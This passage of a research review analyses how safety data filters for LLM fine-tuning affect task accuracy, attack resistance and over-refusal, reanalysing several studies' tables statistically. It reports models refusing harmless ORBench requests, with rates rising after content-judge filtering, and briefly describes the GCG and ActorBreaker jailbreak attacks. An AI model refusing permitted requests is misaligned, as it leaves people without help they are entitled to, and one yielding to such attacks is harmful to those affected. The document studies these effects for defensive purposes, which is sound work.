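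The control's score cancels out of the equation, so the equation holds even if that score is wrong, but the split between the two effects depends on it. If the control scores a point too low, the effect of having less data looks a point too large and the filter's damage looks a point too small. Averaging the control's score over several random deletions reduces this error.

The composition effect is also the net result of lost skills, changes in format and any benefit from deleting poor examples. A value of zero could therefore mean that the filter deleted nothing important or that a gain on one topic offset a loss on another.

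The random-deletion control matches the number of examples that the filter deletes, but not the amount of text. Suppose the examples the filter deletes are 1.5 times as long as the average. Deleting a fifth of the examples then removes 30% of the text, while random deletion removes about 20%. Part of the apparent composition effect would therefore come from having less text. This matters most for filters like LARF that rank long answers as risky. For SimpleLoRIF, which often deletes short answers, the comparison would usually understate the composition effect.

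A stricter control would randomly delete examples from each part of the dataset at the same rate as the filter. For Tulu 3 and SimpleLoRIF, that would mean deleting a random 7.9% of NuminaMath, a random 19.4% of the grade-school problems, and so on. If the resulting model scored the same as the filtered one, the loss would come from how heavily the filter cut some parts compared with others. If it scored higher, the filter must have removed the more valuable examples within those parts. Reddy and colleagues didn't train such a model, but their released scores would let someone else train one.

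### The five-way comparison on Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues' experiment on Tulu 3 has all the parts needed for the equation. They prepared five versions of the dataset. One was complete, and each of the other four had 20% of the examples removed by a different method: random deletion, the content judge, bidirectional anchoring or SimpleLoRIF.

They trained four models on each version: Llama 3.1 8B and three much smaller ones, Olmo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They did each training run with three random seeds, for 60 runs in all, and tested the models on six measures of task accuracy, and also on over-refusal and resistance to attack. For each score they report the mean of the three runs and its standard error, which estimates how far a three-run mean typically is from the mean of a very large number of runs.

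All four reduced versions are the same size, so differences between them come from what the filters deleted or from chance. The judge's version is nearly a second random-removal control, because most of its deletions were probably random.

Reddy and colleagues don't say whether they drew a new random fifth to delete for each seed. If all three runs deleted the same fifth, the standard error leaves out the variation from that choice, though this variation should be small with about 188,000 deletions. Three runs are also very few for estimating a standard error, which matters a good deal for the largest loss in the results.

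### A ten-point loss on grade-school maths

They measured that loss by training Llama 3.2 1B on the version filtered with bidirectional anchoring and testing it on GSM8K. The model scored 33.4% with all the data (standard error 0.7), 31.9% after random removal (0.6) and 23.5% after bidirectional anchoring (4.9). The table separates the effect of having less data from the composition effect, which is the difference between random removal and bidirectional anchoring. For independent runs, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, so for the composition effect it is $\sqrt{4.9^2+0.6^2}\approx 4.9$.

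| Comparison | Change in points | Standard error | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity effect: random removal minus full data | −1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Composition effect: bidirectional anchoring minus random removal | −8.4 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Total: bidirectional anchoring minus full data | −9.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

At face value, the filter's choice of examples accounts for 85% of the loss. Having less data may well have caused none of it, since the model trained on the judge's mostly random selection scored 33.9%, slightly more than the model trained on all the data.

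The composition effect is much less certain than its size suggests. With many runs, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 1.7 standard errors in either direction about 9% of the time. With three runs, the standard error is itself a rough estimate, and the figure rises to about 23% under a t-test that allows for this. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of nearly 30 points to a gain of more than 10.

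A standard error of 4.9 from three runs means a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Reddy and colleagues don't give the individual scores, and very different sets of scores would fit these figures. The runs could have scored about 14, 28 and 28, with one run doing much worse than the other two. They could also have scored about 15, 23 and 32, in which case one filtered model did as well as the control.

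Scores can also vary widely between runs without any filter. Qwen's GSM8K score after training on all of Tulu 3 had a standard error of 8.2, even larger than the one here. The smaller Llama's ten-point loss also didn't recur in the other models. The composition effects of bidirectional anchoring on GSM8K were +2.5 points for Qwen, −2.0 for Olmo and −0.3 for the larger Llama. The larger Llama may have already known enough arithmetic not to need the deleted examples, but that explanation works less well for Olmo, which is about the same size as the smaller Llama.

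This loss also stands out partly because it is the largest loss among 72 composition effects, one for each combination of three filters, four models and six accuracy tests. Several of these would probably reach 1.7 standard errors even if no filter had any effect, and picking the largest loss tends to exaggerate its size.

The filter could plausibly have caused the loss by deleting a large share of Tulu 3's simple arithmetic, since He and colleagues found many sums among the examples that bidirectional anchoring ranked highest with one of their reference sets. However, Reddy and colleagues don't break down the filter's deletions by subject. SimpleLoRIF deleted nearly a fifth of the grade-school problems, and its model still scored 32.6%, so moderate losses of this material seem to do little harm.

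This is reason to recheck the result, but it doesn't show that bidirectional anchoring damages a small model's arithmetic. If the true loss is 8.4 points and the runs keep varying this much, about ten runs of each version would probably be enough to detect it. Counting the grade-school problems that the filter deleted would take less work and could come first. If the count were high, the next step would be to put those problems back, delete the same number of other examples at random and train again.

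### Experiments with a missing comparison

Other studies of filters allow only part of this calculation. Li and colleagues used LARF, SEAL and bidirectional anchoring to each delete 2,000 of 10,000 examples, then compared the resulting models with a random-deletion baseline averaged over three runs. They report no task scores for models trained on all 10,000, so their results give the composition effect but not the quantity effect. If deleting any 2,000 examples lowered scores by three points, their results wouldn't show it. They conclude that their filtering doesn't reduce task performance, but the comparison supports only the claim that deleting the examples LARF chooses affects performance about as much as deleting random ones.

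Zhang and colleagues report only attack success rates for the models they trained on filtered data, not task scores, so DataShield's effect on task accuracy is unknown. They do say that designing data that is both safe and useful, especially for long reasoning, is a challenge for real applications.

Filter papers don't include a control that removes examples at random for safety either, but comparing their filters with weaker ones partly makes up for it. For Llama 3.1 trained on Alpaca, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 58.25% after a filter called GradSafe deleted a fifth of the examples and 32.5% after DataShield deleted the same number. Having less data can't explain that difference. The same comparison would work for task accuracy if the papers reported it.

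A small experiment by He and colleagues shows why a developer should also test the model before fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of 100 GSM8K problems and tested each resulting model on 500 other problems. The sets were the same size, so any difference in accuracy between these models comes from the sets' composition or from chance.

| 100 training problems from GSM8K | Accuracy |
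|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.4% |
| Random | 21.0% |
| Highest gradient scores | 21.0% |
| Lowest gradient scores | 19.2% |

A safety filter would keep the lowest-scoring problems. Training on them raised accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 2.6 points for random problems. He and colleagues describe the results as similar, but a small drop in the final score can be most of the gain from fine-tuning, as this 1.8-point drop was.

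This gap is also uncertain, at about 1.8 standard errors over five runs, and a set of the 100 lowest-scoring problems is far more extreme than a dataset that keeps 80% of its examples. Still, a developer who pays for fine-tuning cares how much it improves the model, so the original model's score should be reported with the other three.

### What the usual tests miss

Even perfect controls can only detect damage that the test measures. LARF and DataShield tend to flag long, structured or open-ended answers, and content judges give advice lower scores. Most of the tests in these studies score much shorter answers. In MMLU Pro and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model chooses an option. In PubMedQA, it answers yes, no or maybe. GSM8K and MATH are scored on the final result, and HumanEval and MBPP on whether a program runs correctly.

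Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever. One model explains how to measure the temperature, how to keep the child comfortable and which symptoms need a doctor. Another, trained without such answers, replies "See a doctor if you're worried." Both could give the same answers on a multiple-choice medical exam and score equally, even though the first gives far more useful advice.

IFEval, another test that Reddy and colleagues use, comes a little closer because it checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a minimum length, but it doesn't check whether the advice is good.

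Some scores are also too low to fall much further. On MedQA, the small Llama and Olmo models scored between 19% and 23% with every version of Tulu 3, roughly what guessing would give on questions with four or five options. The models showed no medical knowledge for a filter to reduce, so an unchanged score is no evidence that the filter is safe for medical data.

A better test would require the kind of answer that the filter deletes. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test for medical advice. Each model is given health conversations from HealthBench and answers the last message in its own words. GPT-4 then scores the answer against physician-written criteria, some of which add points and some of which subtract them.

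PatientSafetyBench measures safety separately, using another language model to rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as safe. Separate scores matter because a model that became evasive could look safer while giving worse advice. On a sample of the safety ratings, clinicians agreed with the rating model's verdict 88.8% of the time. Checklist scoring favors longer answers because they have more chances to meet a criterion, though the criteria that deduct points should limit this bias.

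For any other subject, a developer could build a test from its own data. Before training, it would hold out of every training set a few hundred examples that the filter scores as risky and a few hundred that it scores as safe. Graders who don't know which model wrote which answer would then compare the full-data, random-removal and filtered models on these prompts. They should mark against written criteria instead of the dataset's own answers, some of which are poor. If the filtered model did worse than the random-removal model only on the risky group, it would probably be because the filter had removed examples of that kind.

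Coding assistants need a test of how well they recover from error messages. HumanEval and MBPP score finished programs, so they wouldn't detect a decline in this ability. SimpleLoRIF deleted some NuminaMath examples that could have taught it, including one in which the error came from a missing library, SciPy. A developer could recreate that situation by removing a library the model is likely to use, then counting how often each version of the model still solves the problem.

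## How much task accuracy is lost, and on which datasets?

When a filter deletes a fifth of the data, the trained model usually scores within a point or two of a model trained after random deletion. Li and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues report enough scores for 99 such comparisons, across five filters and nine tests. The filtered model scored lower in 37 of them, the same in 6 and higher in 56, and only five of the losses exceeded two points. Many of the comparisons share a control, so one control run that scores low by chance can produce several apparent gains, but the figures show no general loss of skill.

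### Code, biomedical questions and maths

Datasets that teach a single task are the simplest cases. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of code (Magicoder), biomedical questions (PubMedQA) and competition maths (part of MetaMath), and had each filter delete 2,000. All three datasets are ordinary technical material, so nearly all the deleted examples were permissible training data.

Each cell in the table gives task accuracy, then the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, both in per cent. GPT-4o rated how harmful each response to the harmful requests was, and an attack counted as successful only if the response got the highest rating.

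| Training data and test | Model | Random deletion | LARF | SEAL | Bidirectional anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder, HumanEval | Llama 3 | 53.05 / 28.00 | 53.05 / 22.00 | 53.05 / 31.00 | 51.22 / 25.25 |
| Magicoder, HumanEval | Llama 3.1 | 62.50 / 14.50 | 62.80 / 10.25 | 62.20 / 11.00 | 64.02 / 10.75 |
| Magicoder, HumanEval | Qwen2.5 | 71.95 / 37.50 | 72.56 / 31.50 | 71.95 / 35.50 | 73.78 / 33.25 |
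| PubMedQA | Llama 3 | 76.5 / 29.25 | 76.8 / 28.75 | 76.4 / 27.75 | 76.8 / 32.75 |
| PubMedQA | Llama 3.1 | 76.5 / 11.00 | 76.8 / 10.25 | 77.2 / 18.00 | 76.4 / 20.50 |
| PubMedQA | Qwen2.5 | 75.7 / 25.75 | 75.2 / 20.50 | 76.0 / 23.00 | 76.0 / 22.50 |
| MetaMath, MATH | Llama 3 | 21.22 / 18.75 | 21.34 / 18.00 | 21.32 / 19.50 | 21.60 / 18.00 |
| MetaMath, MATH | Llama 3.1 | 28.36 / 14.50 | 29.02 / 14.50 | 29.44 / 15.75 | 27.82 / 16.50 |
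| MetaMath, MATH | Qwen2.5 | 36.77 / 26.25 | 36.74 / 25.50 | 36.80 / 25.50 | 36.78 / 25.50 |

The largest loss is for Llama 3 on code, where accuracy was 53.05% after random deletion and 51.22% after bidirectional anchoring, a difference of only three of HumanEval's 164 problems. The other two models solved two and a half and three more problems with bidirectional anchoring than with random deletion. Chance explains this pattern better than a loss of important code examples, which should have lowered accuracy for all three models.

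Li and colleagues say they averaged three random-deletion runs, but three whole-number scores can't average 102.5 problems, so they may have used a different number of runs for that control.

The paper concludes that every filter stayed within 1% of random deletion. That isn't quite right in percentage points, since four of the 27 filtered scores differ from the random-deletion control by more than one point. But three of those four are gains, and the average change for each filter is +0.2 points.

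These tests vary in how small a loss they can detect. If two equally good models disagree on a tenth of the problems, with one right and the other wrong, chance typically separates their scores by about 2.5 points on HumanEval, 1.4 points on PubMedQA's 500 questions and 0.45 points on MATH's 5,000 problems. The maths results are therefore the most informative. They range from a loss of 0.54 points to a gain of 1.08, so a true loss of two points is unlikely. On HumanEval, a single comparison could easily miss a loss of four points. Scores also vary between training runs, and Li and colleagues don't report how much theirs varied.

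Li and colleagues' training method may also have kept the losses small. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. In these task experiments, they added the matrices to only two of the weight matrices in each layer, compared with all the linear ones in their experiments on safety damage. Lighter training changes the model less, so its score depends more on what it could already do and less on which examples it saw. They don't report the original models' task scores, so we can't tell how much fine-tuning improved them. If it added three points on HumanEval, losing a fifth of that gain would mean solving about one fewer problem.

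The filters differed more in safety than in accuracy. On code, LARF lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 6 percentage points. On biomedical questions, it lowered Qwen's rate by 5.25 points but the two Llama models' rates by less than one. On maths, it changed the number of successful attacks by at most three out of 400 requests, and Llama 3.1's rate stayed at 14.5%, although Li and colleagues say that LARF lowered the rate in every case.

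On average, SEAL and bidirectional anchoring left the attack success rate almost unchanged, while LARF lowered it by 2.7 points. Both made Llama 3.1 less safe on biomedical questions than random deletion did, with attack success rates of 18% after SEAL and 20.5% after bidirectional anchoring, compared with 11% after random deletion. In these experiments, the two filters neither reduced accuracy nor reliably improved safety.

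Li and colleagues also fine-tuned three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, on PubMedQA. LARF's deletions lowered the attack success rate by 6 points for one of them and by less than a point for the other two. They report no task scores for these models, so it is unclear whether larger models lose any accuracy.

### Four models trained on Tulu 3

Tulu 3 mixes training data for many skills, so a filter could in principle damage one skill but not others. Reddy and colleagues tested six skills: general knowledge (MMLU Pro), following instructions (IFEval), grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH 500), writing short Python programs (MBPP) and answering medical exam questions (MedQA).

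Each cell gives two scores, the first after random deletion and the second after SimpleLoRIF. The last two rows are attack success rates, where lower is better. GCG is the attack that uses an optimised string of characters. ActorBreaker works towards a harmful request over a conversation, starting with innocent questions about related people, organisations or objects.

| Test | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
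|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 21.3 → 22.4 | 15.4 → 15.8 | 14.3 → 13.6 | 31.1 → 31.6 |
| IFEval | 45.2 → 46.1 | 44.2 → 43.4 | 39.5 → 38.0 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GSM8K | 52.8 → 58.1 | 31.9 → 32.6 | 36.4 → 36.7 | 68.3 → 67.5 |
| MATH 500 | 31.2 → 32.7 | 15.2 → 14.7 | 7.7 → 9.1 | 41.0 → 41.7 |
| MBPP | 40.4 → 40.2 | 23.7 → 25.6 | 8.5 → 12.7 | 55.4 → 55.2 |
| MedQA | 28.1 → 27.1 | 21.4 → 19.8 | 22.4 → 23.0 | 45.6 → 45.9 |
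| GCG attacks | 52.0 → 37.0 | 40.0 → 30.3 | 48.0 → 41.3 | 9.7 → 7.0 |
| ActorBreaker attacks | 41.7 → 36.3 | 43.3 → 39.7 | 46.0 → 43.3 | 43.7 → 37.7 |

SimpleLoRIF's models were more accurate in 15 of the 24 comparisons with random deletion and less accurate in nine. The largest loss, 1.6 points for the smaller Llama on MedQA, means little because that model scored at about chance level. The clearest loss is Olmo's 1.5 points on IFEval, which is more than three times the standard error. But Olmo scored 38.0% both after filtering and after training on all of Tulu 3, so the filtered model did no worse than the unfiltered one, and random deletion happened to do better than both.

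The larger Llama provides the best evidence because it scores well above chance on every test. All six changes in its accuracy are smaller than one percentage point. On MedQA it scored between 45.1% and 45.9% with every version of the dataset, including the full one. A loss would be hard to detect in the smaller models' MedQA scores and almost as hard to detect in their MMLU Pro scores, since most MMLU Pro questions have ten options and guessing would get roughly a tenth of them right.

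Some of the reported gains look too large to come from filtering alone. Reddy and colleagues say that their filtering largely preserves or even improves capability. Qwen improved most over full-data training, with its IFEval score rising from 37.2% to 46.1% and its MATH 500 score from 26.3% to 32.7%. But the full-data IFEval score has a standard error of 7.4 points, and Qwen scored above 45% with all four reduced datasets. Two full-data runs at 44.6% and one at 22.4% would give exactly the reported mean and standard error. If that is what happened, one training run went badly, and filtering explains only a small part of the IFEval improvement.

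One run of the random-deletion control also seems to have scored near zero. Olmo averaged 8.5% on MBPP after random deletion, with a standard error of 4.3 points, which fits two runs near 12.8% and one near zero. SimpleLoRIF's 12.7% equals the full-data score, so its 4.2-point lead over the control is probably due to that one run.

Deleting a random fifth of Tulu 3 barely lowered scores. Excluding Qwen, whose full-data runs were erratic, the average over the other 18 scores was 0.1 points lower than with the full data. The dataset apparently contains enough examples of each skill for these models to do without 188,000 of them. This also helps explain why it matters so little which examples are deleted, since many similar ones remain.

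The other two filters also stayed close to random deletion overall. The average change was +0.4 points for the content judge and −0.2 for bidirectional anchoring, including the smaller Llama's uncertain 8.4-point loss on GSM8K. The remaining losses of more than two points are all unremarkable given their standard errors. Two are on MMLU Pro with the larger Llama, where the control's score has a standard error of 2.3, and two are on MATH 500 with the smaller Llama.

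SimpleLoRIF's accuracy came with a safety gain, which Reddy and colleagues summarise as a fall of up to 22% in GCG attack success. That is the relative drop for Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.67 percentage points, from 47.67% with all the data to 37.00%. The larger Llama's rate fell by only 4.7 points, from 11.7% to 7.0%, but this was a relative drop of 40%.

The gains over full data were smaller against ActorBreaker, at 3 to 7 points, and more than a third of the attacks still succeeded on every model. Bidirectional anchoring changed both attack success rates by less than three points on every model. A developer using it on Tulu 3 would have risked losing accuracy on simple maths while gaining little or no safety.

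### Refusing more harmless requests

The accuracy tests above would not show an increase in over-refusal, which Reddy and colleagues measured separately with ORBench. The table gives the percentage of ORBench's harmless requests that each model refused.

| Version of Tulu 3 | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 65.3 | 70.9 | 49.5 | 68.6 |
| Random deletion | 69.7 | 61.6 | 47.7 | 63.8 |
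| Content judge | 69.2 | 70.0 | 57.3 | 73.5 |
| Bidirectional anchoring | 63.6 | 55.7 | 47.6 | 71.7 |
| SimpleLoRIF | 65.1 | 67.1 | 51.1 | 66.5 |

All the over-refusal rates are high because ORBench consists of requests that look suspicious and Tulu 3 includes a lot of safety training. SimpleLoRIF changed the rates little compared with full data, with three models refusing less often and Olmo slightly more often. The SimpleLoRIF models therefore didn't become more resistant to attack simply by refusing everything that looked dangerous. Over-refusal was 3 to 6 points higher with SimpleLoRIF than with random deletion for three of the four models, but only the smaller Llama's increase is clearly larger than the noise.

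The content judge had a worse effect. Three of its four models refused 8 to 10 points more of the harmless requests than after random deletion. This is surprising because the judge probably deleted most of its examples at random, and it suggests that the small share it deleted non-randomly mattered. The judge gives low scores to answers on sensitive subjects even when the answers are fine, so it may have removed examples that teach a model to help with alarming but harmless requests. Nobody has tested this by putting the examples back.

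The size of the effect is also uncertain. Randomly deleting a fifth of the data lowered the smaller Llama's over-refusal by 9 points, which is hard to explain by the deletion itself. Compared with training on the full data, over-refusal after filtering by the judge was 4 to 8 points higher for three models and one point lower for the fourth. Resistance to attack hardly improved, with GCG attacks succeeding about five points less often than after random deletion for Qwen and one or two points less often for the rest. If a content judge does damage a general assistant at this removal rate, the damage is more likely to appear in over-refusal than in maths or coding scores.

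### Datasets seeded with harmful examples

Deleting examples should reduce task accuracy less when part of the dataset is material that nobody wants the model to learn. Some experiments use such data, so their results are weak evidence of how much filtering a harmless dataset would reduce accuracy.

Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. They used SEAL to delete 20% of the mixture. Unsafe exchanges made up 19.6% of it, so a perfect filter would have deleted almost nothing useful. In another experiment, they used about 50,000 harmless examples from OpenOrca and deleted 10%.

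The results measure answer quality instead of accuracy. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the same model trained on all the data and picked the better answer, so a win rate above 50% means that deletion improved the answers. The task columns in the table use SlimOrca test questions, and the safety columns use HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions.

| Data and removal rate | Model | Task: random deletion | Task: SEAL | Safety: random deletion | Safety: SEAL |
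|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, 20% | Llama 3 8B | 50.80 | 53.88 | 56.31 | 69.29 |
| Seeded, 20% | Merlinite 7B | 55.00 | 55.78 | 49.97 | 61.50 |
| Seeded, 20% | Pythia 2.8B | 41.25 | 49.53 | 55.51 | 54.51 |
| Harmless, 10% | Llama 2 7B | 48.75 | 49.84 | 53.48 | 52.58 |

On the seeded data, SEAL's models answered the task questions about as well as the full-data models or better. The improvement isn't all due to SEAL, because random deletion also raised Merlinite's score by five points. When Shen and colleagues used Pythia instead of Phi-3, another small model, to select Merlinite's examples, the task gain was 4.8 points, slightly less than with random deletion. The safety gain, averaged over HEx-PHI and a dialogue test, was still about 16 points, compared with 5 for random deletion.

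Random deletion lowered Pythia's task win rate to 41.25%, removing roughly 18,000 good examples along with 4,000 unsafe ones. SEAL kept the win rate at 49.53%, probably because more of the fifth of the data it removed was unsafe. Shen and colleagues suggest that losing good examples hurts a weak model more than a strong one. They had to align Pythia themselves before fine-tuning it, and it started with less skill than the other models.

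SEAL still wrongly ranked some harmless examples low. One example near the bottom of its ranking for Llama 3 is a request for a sentence stating that the European University Association has its headquarters in Brussels, paired with an answer that does so. A customer would have no reason to expect a safety filter to delete this example.

When SEAL removed 10% of the harmless data, its task win rate was 49.84%, a loss of 0.16 points. Shen and colleagues attribute this to having fewer examples, but it may not be a real loss. The reported rates are consistent with a test of 640 prompts, where 0.16 points is a single prompt and chance alone would typically shift the result by about two points. The safety gain was just as slight, and random deletion did a little better than SEAL on HEx-PHI, so filtering this data with SEAL had no clear effect on task performance or safety.

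Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, also used seeded data. Their representation filter, SAFT, needs no harmful reference answers. It takes the model's activations $z_i$ for every example, subtracts their average $\mu$, and finds the direction $v_1$ along which they vary most. The score is the squared distance along that direction:

$$s_i = \langle z_i-\mu,\ v_1\rangle^2$$

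SAFT's scoring works if harmful examples lie further from the average than harmless ones. SAFT can also average the score over several directions. It deletes every example that scores above a threshold, which Choi and colleagues set using 100 labelled examples.

In tests of SAFT, a safety filter, Llama 2 was trained on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, 10% to 30% of them harmful. With 10% harmful data, a classifier judged 35.2% of the model's responses harmful after training on the unfiltered data, 32.8% after random deletion, and 27.6% after filtering with SAFT. With 30% harmful data, the figures were 40.9%, 37.5% and 29.6%.

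Choi and colleagues measured helpfulness with two automatic metrics of how closely the model's answers to harmless questions matched the dataset's own. On BLEURT, which compares meaning, SAFT's models scored between 0.498 and 0.526, always within 0.01 of random deletion. On ROUGE-L, which counts words shared in the same order, the differences were at most 0.003. In a further experiment with 3,000 dialogues from another source, an unknown share of them harmful, SAFT's model was less harmful and scored slightly higher on helpfulness.

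These measures may not be sensitive enough to detect a loss of useful examples. The unfiltered model scored 0.511 on BLEURT when all its training examples were harmless and 0.504 when 30% were harmful. If replacing almost a third of the examples with harmful ones changes the score so little, the loss of some useful ones could easily go undetected.

SAFT probably also deleted more than a fifth of the data in the 30% case. Choi and colleagues don't give a removal rate, but they report how accurately the filter identified harmful examples. At their best setting, it removed about 530 of the 900 harmful examples and about 450 harmless ones. Together these make up a third of the dataset, and the 450 are more than a fifth of the harmless examples.

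Choi and colleagues also trained a model after deleting exactly the 900 examples with harmful labels. It scored 0.509 on BLEURT, against 0.526 for SAFT, and slightly more of its responses were harmful (32.0% against 29.6%). They take this as a sign that some harmless-looking examples also weaken safety, though the gap is small enough that it could also be due to chance. Deletion did not reduce helpfulness in either case.

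### Which tasks lose most?

The studies by Li and colleagues and by Reddy and colleagues both compare accuracy after filtering with accuracy after random deletion, so their results allow a rough ranking of datasets. The table averages the accuracy changes over models and filters and lists the worst first. It leaves out the content judge filter because most of its deletions were probably random.

| Training data and test | Comparisons | Average change in points | Largest loss in points |
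|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, IFEval (following instructions) | 8 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3, GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 8 | −0.3 | 8.4 |
| Tulu 3, MedQA (medical exams) | 8 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| Tulu 3, MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 9 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| Tulu 3, MATH 500 (competition maths) | 8 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| MetaMath, MATH (competition maths) | 9 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
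| Magicoder, HumanEval (programming) | 9 | +0.2 | 1.8 |
| Tulu 3, MBPP (programming) | 8 | +1.8 | 0.2 |

The order of the tests shouldn't carry much weight. No test's average loss reaches half a point, and the averages for all tests except MBPP are within 0.6 points of each other. More than half of MBPP's lead comes from Olmo's failed control run. GSM8K ranks near the top because of one result for the smaller Llama. Without that result, its average would be a gain of 0.8 points.

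On IFEval, both gradient filters lowered the scores of Olmo and the smaller Llama by 0.8 to 1.5 points relative to each model's control, while Qwen and the larger Llama gained a little. A small loss in instruction following would make sense if the filters removed direct, obedient answers. However, the two filters share that control, so the four losses amount to only two fairly independent ones. Compared with training on the full data, Olmo lost nothing and the smaller Llama lost less than a point.

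Neither study shows that filtering reduces accuracy more on specialised data than on a general mixture. If anything, the single-task datasets did slightly better, but that may be due more to the light training Li and colleagues used than to the data. MetaMath also contains many rewritten versions of the same problems, so a filter can delete one version and leave others that teach the same method. A small dataset of expert answers with little repetition would be less protected from such deletions, but none of these experiments used one.

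### When the flagged format is the task itself

Filters often flag numbered steps, long explanations or worked sums, so we might expect the accuracy loss to be greatest on tasks that require one of these formats. LARF provides a rough test, because Li and colleagues counted the features of its 1,000 worst-scoring examples separately for each dataset and model.

LARF's average change was +0.3 points on code, +0.25 on maths and zero on PubMedQA. These differences are too small to mean anything, but they don't support the expectation that code and maths would lose more accuracy than PubMedQA, where answers are almost never written as lists and the test asks only for yes, no or maybe.

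Comparing models on the same dataset gives a finer test. Among the 1,000 worst-scoring Magicoder examples, 602 had point-by-point answers with Llama 3, 629 with Llama 3.1 and 288 with Qwen, so LARF probably removed much more of this format for the Llama models. Llama 3's HumanEval score did not change, Llama 3.1's rose by 0.3 points and Qwen's rose by 0.6. The Llama models did slightly worse than Qwen, as expected, but the 0.6-point range equals one of HumanEval's 164 problems.

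The maths results are equally weak evidence for the same pattern. LARF's worst-scoring MetaMath solutions were about twice the average length with Llama 3 and Qwen, and one and a half times with Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 gained 0.7 points on MATH, while the other two hardly changed. The pattern reverses on PubMedQA, where Qwen's filter favoured long answers least and Qwen was the only model to lose accuracy.

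The Tulu 3 results do not reliably show that MATH 500 scores depend on the number of relevant training examples. SimpleLoRIF cut some kinds of maths more heavily than others but largely spared NuminaMath, which is closer in style to MATH 500 than the grade-school problems are. Its models trained on about 15% more NuminaMath examples than the random-deletion models and scored 0.8 points higher on MATH 500 on average. The content judge also left slightly more of NuminaMath than random deletion did, but its models scored 1.2 points lower than the random-deletion models. Neither difference is reliable, because each model's score has a standard error of around a point.

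The smaller Llama's loss on GSM8K is the only large loss that would fit the expectation, because GSM8K consists of the kind of arithmetic problems that bidirectional anchoring can rank as risky. However, that loss is uncertain.

HumanEval and MATH are poor tests of whether removing numbered answers hurts performance, because they ignore how an answer is laid out and explained. A better test would use a dataset of repair guides, where nearly every answer has numbered steps, and have graders check whether a reader could follow them. If filtering hurt performance more than random deletion did, and hurt it most in the models whose filters removed the most numbered answers, that would be good evidence that losing the format caused the extra harm.

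## What happens when the filter removes more?

Most task scores for safety filters come from models trained after a filter removed 20% of the data, and the losses at that rate were mostly small. In one experiment, a larger cut reduced the model's safety as well as its task performance. This is surprising because removing more data should make the model less skilled but safer. With no filtering, the model learns from all the data and takes all the damage to its safety, while removing everything means no fine-tuning, so the model learns nothing new and stays as safe as it was.

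### Gains and costs at the margin

A filter deletes the examples with the highest risk scores first, so if the scores are accurate, each further deletion improves safety less. But the task performance lost per deletion won't necessarily shrink, because the scores don't measure usefulness, and examples deleted later may be as useful as those deleted first.

Write $A(r)$ for the attack success rate and $T(r)$ for task accuracy at removal rate $r$, and suppose the developer would give up $\lambda$ points of accuracy to lower the attack success rate by one point. Cutting a little more is worthwhile as long as

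$$-\lambda\,A'(r) \;>\; -T'(r)$$

where the primes denote rates of change. The left side is the safety gained from the next small cut, converted into accuracy points, and the right side is the accuracy lost.

Each additional cut of the same size may lower accuracy by more than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy rises by two points each time the dataset doubles in size. Removing the first fifth of the data then lowers accuracy by about 0.6 points, and removing the second fifth lowers it by about 0.8. Increasing the share removed from 60% to 80% lowers it by two points, because that cut halves the remaining data.

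The best rate also depends on the dataset. In *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) analyse the optimisation problem behind SEAL. They call a training example useful if some model with the best score on the trusted reference data can also fit that example perfectly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the ideal solution puts all the weight on useful examples. The ideal removal rate would then be at least the share of examples that aren't useful, which could be 2% in one dataset and 40% in another.

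The proof doesn't give a developer a cut-off, though. It assumes that a single model could fit every training example perfectly, and the weights SEAL computes in practice never reach exactly zero, so the developer still has to choose one. "Useful" here means compatible with the reference data, so when that data consists of safe answers, a "useful" example may teach nothing about the task.

### Five removal rates on Tulu 3

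Reddy and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the 20% rate. They filtered Tulu 3 at four rates with SimpleLoRIF and with their content judge, trained Llama 3.2 1B three times on each version, and attacked the models with GCG. The table gives the attack success rate with its standard error, and the change from the previous row per 1% of the dataset removed.

| Removal rate | Gradient filter | Change per 1% removed | Content judge | Change per 1% removed |
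|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.00 ± 1.53 | | 38.00 ± 1.53 | |
| 5% | 35.00 ± 1.53 | −0.60 | 36.33 ± 1.86 | −0.33 |
| 10% | 33.67 ± 1.20 | −0.27 | 35.00 ± 1.53 | −0.27 |
| 20% | 30.33 ± 0.33 | −0.33 | 39.00 ± 1.58 | +0.40 |
| 40% | 39.00 ± 0.58 | +0.43 | 43.00 ± 2.52 | +0.20 |

With the gradient filter, the first 5% of deletions improved safety the most per example removed, as expected. The next two rounds of deletions improved it roughly half as much per example. The noise is too large to confirm this pattern, since the fall between 5% and 10% was 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.9.

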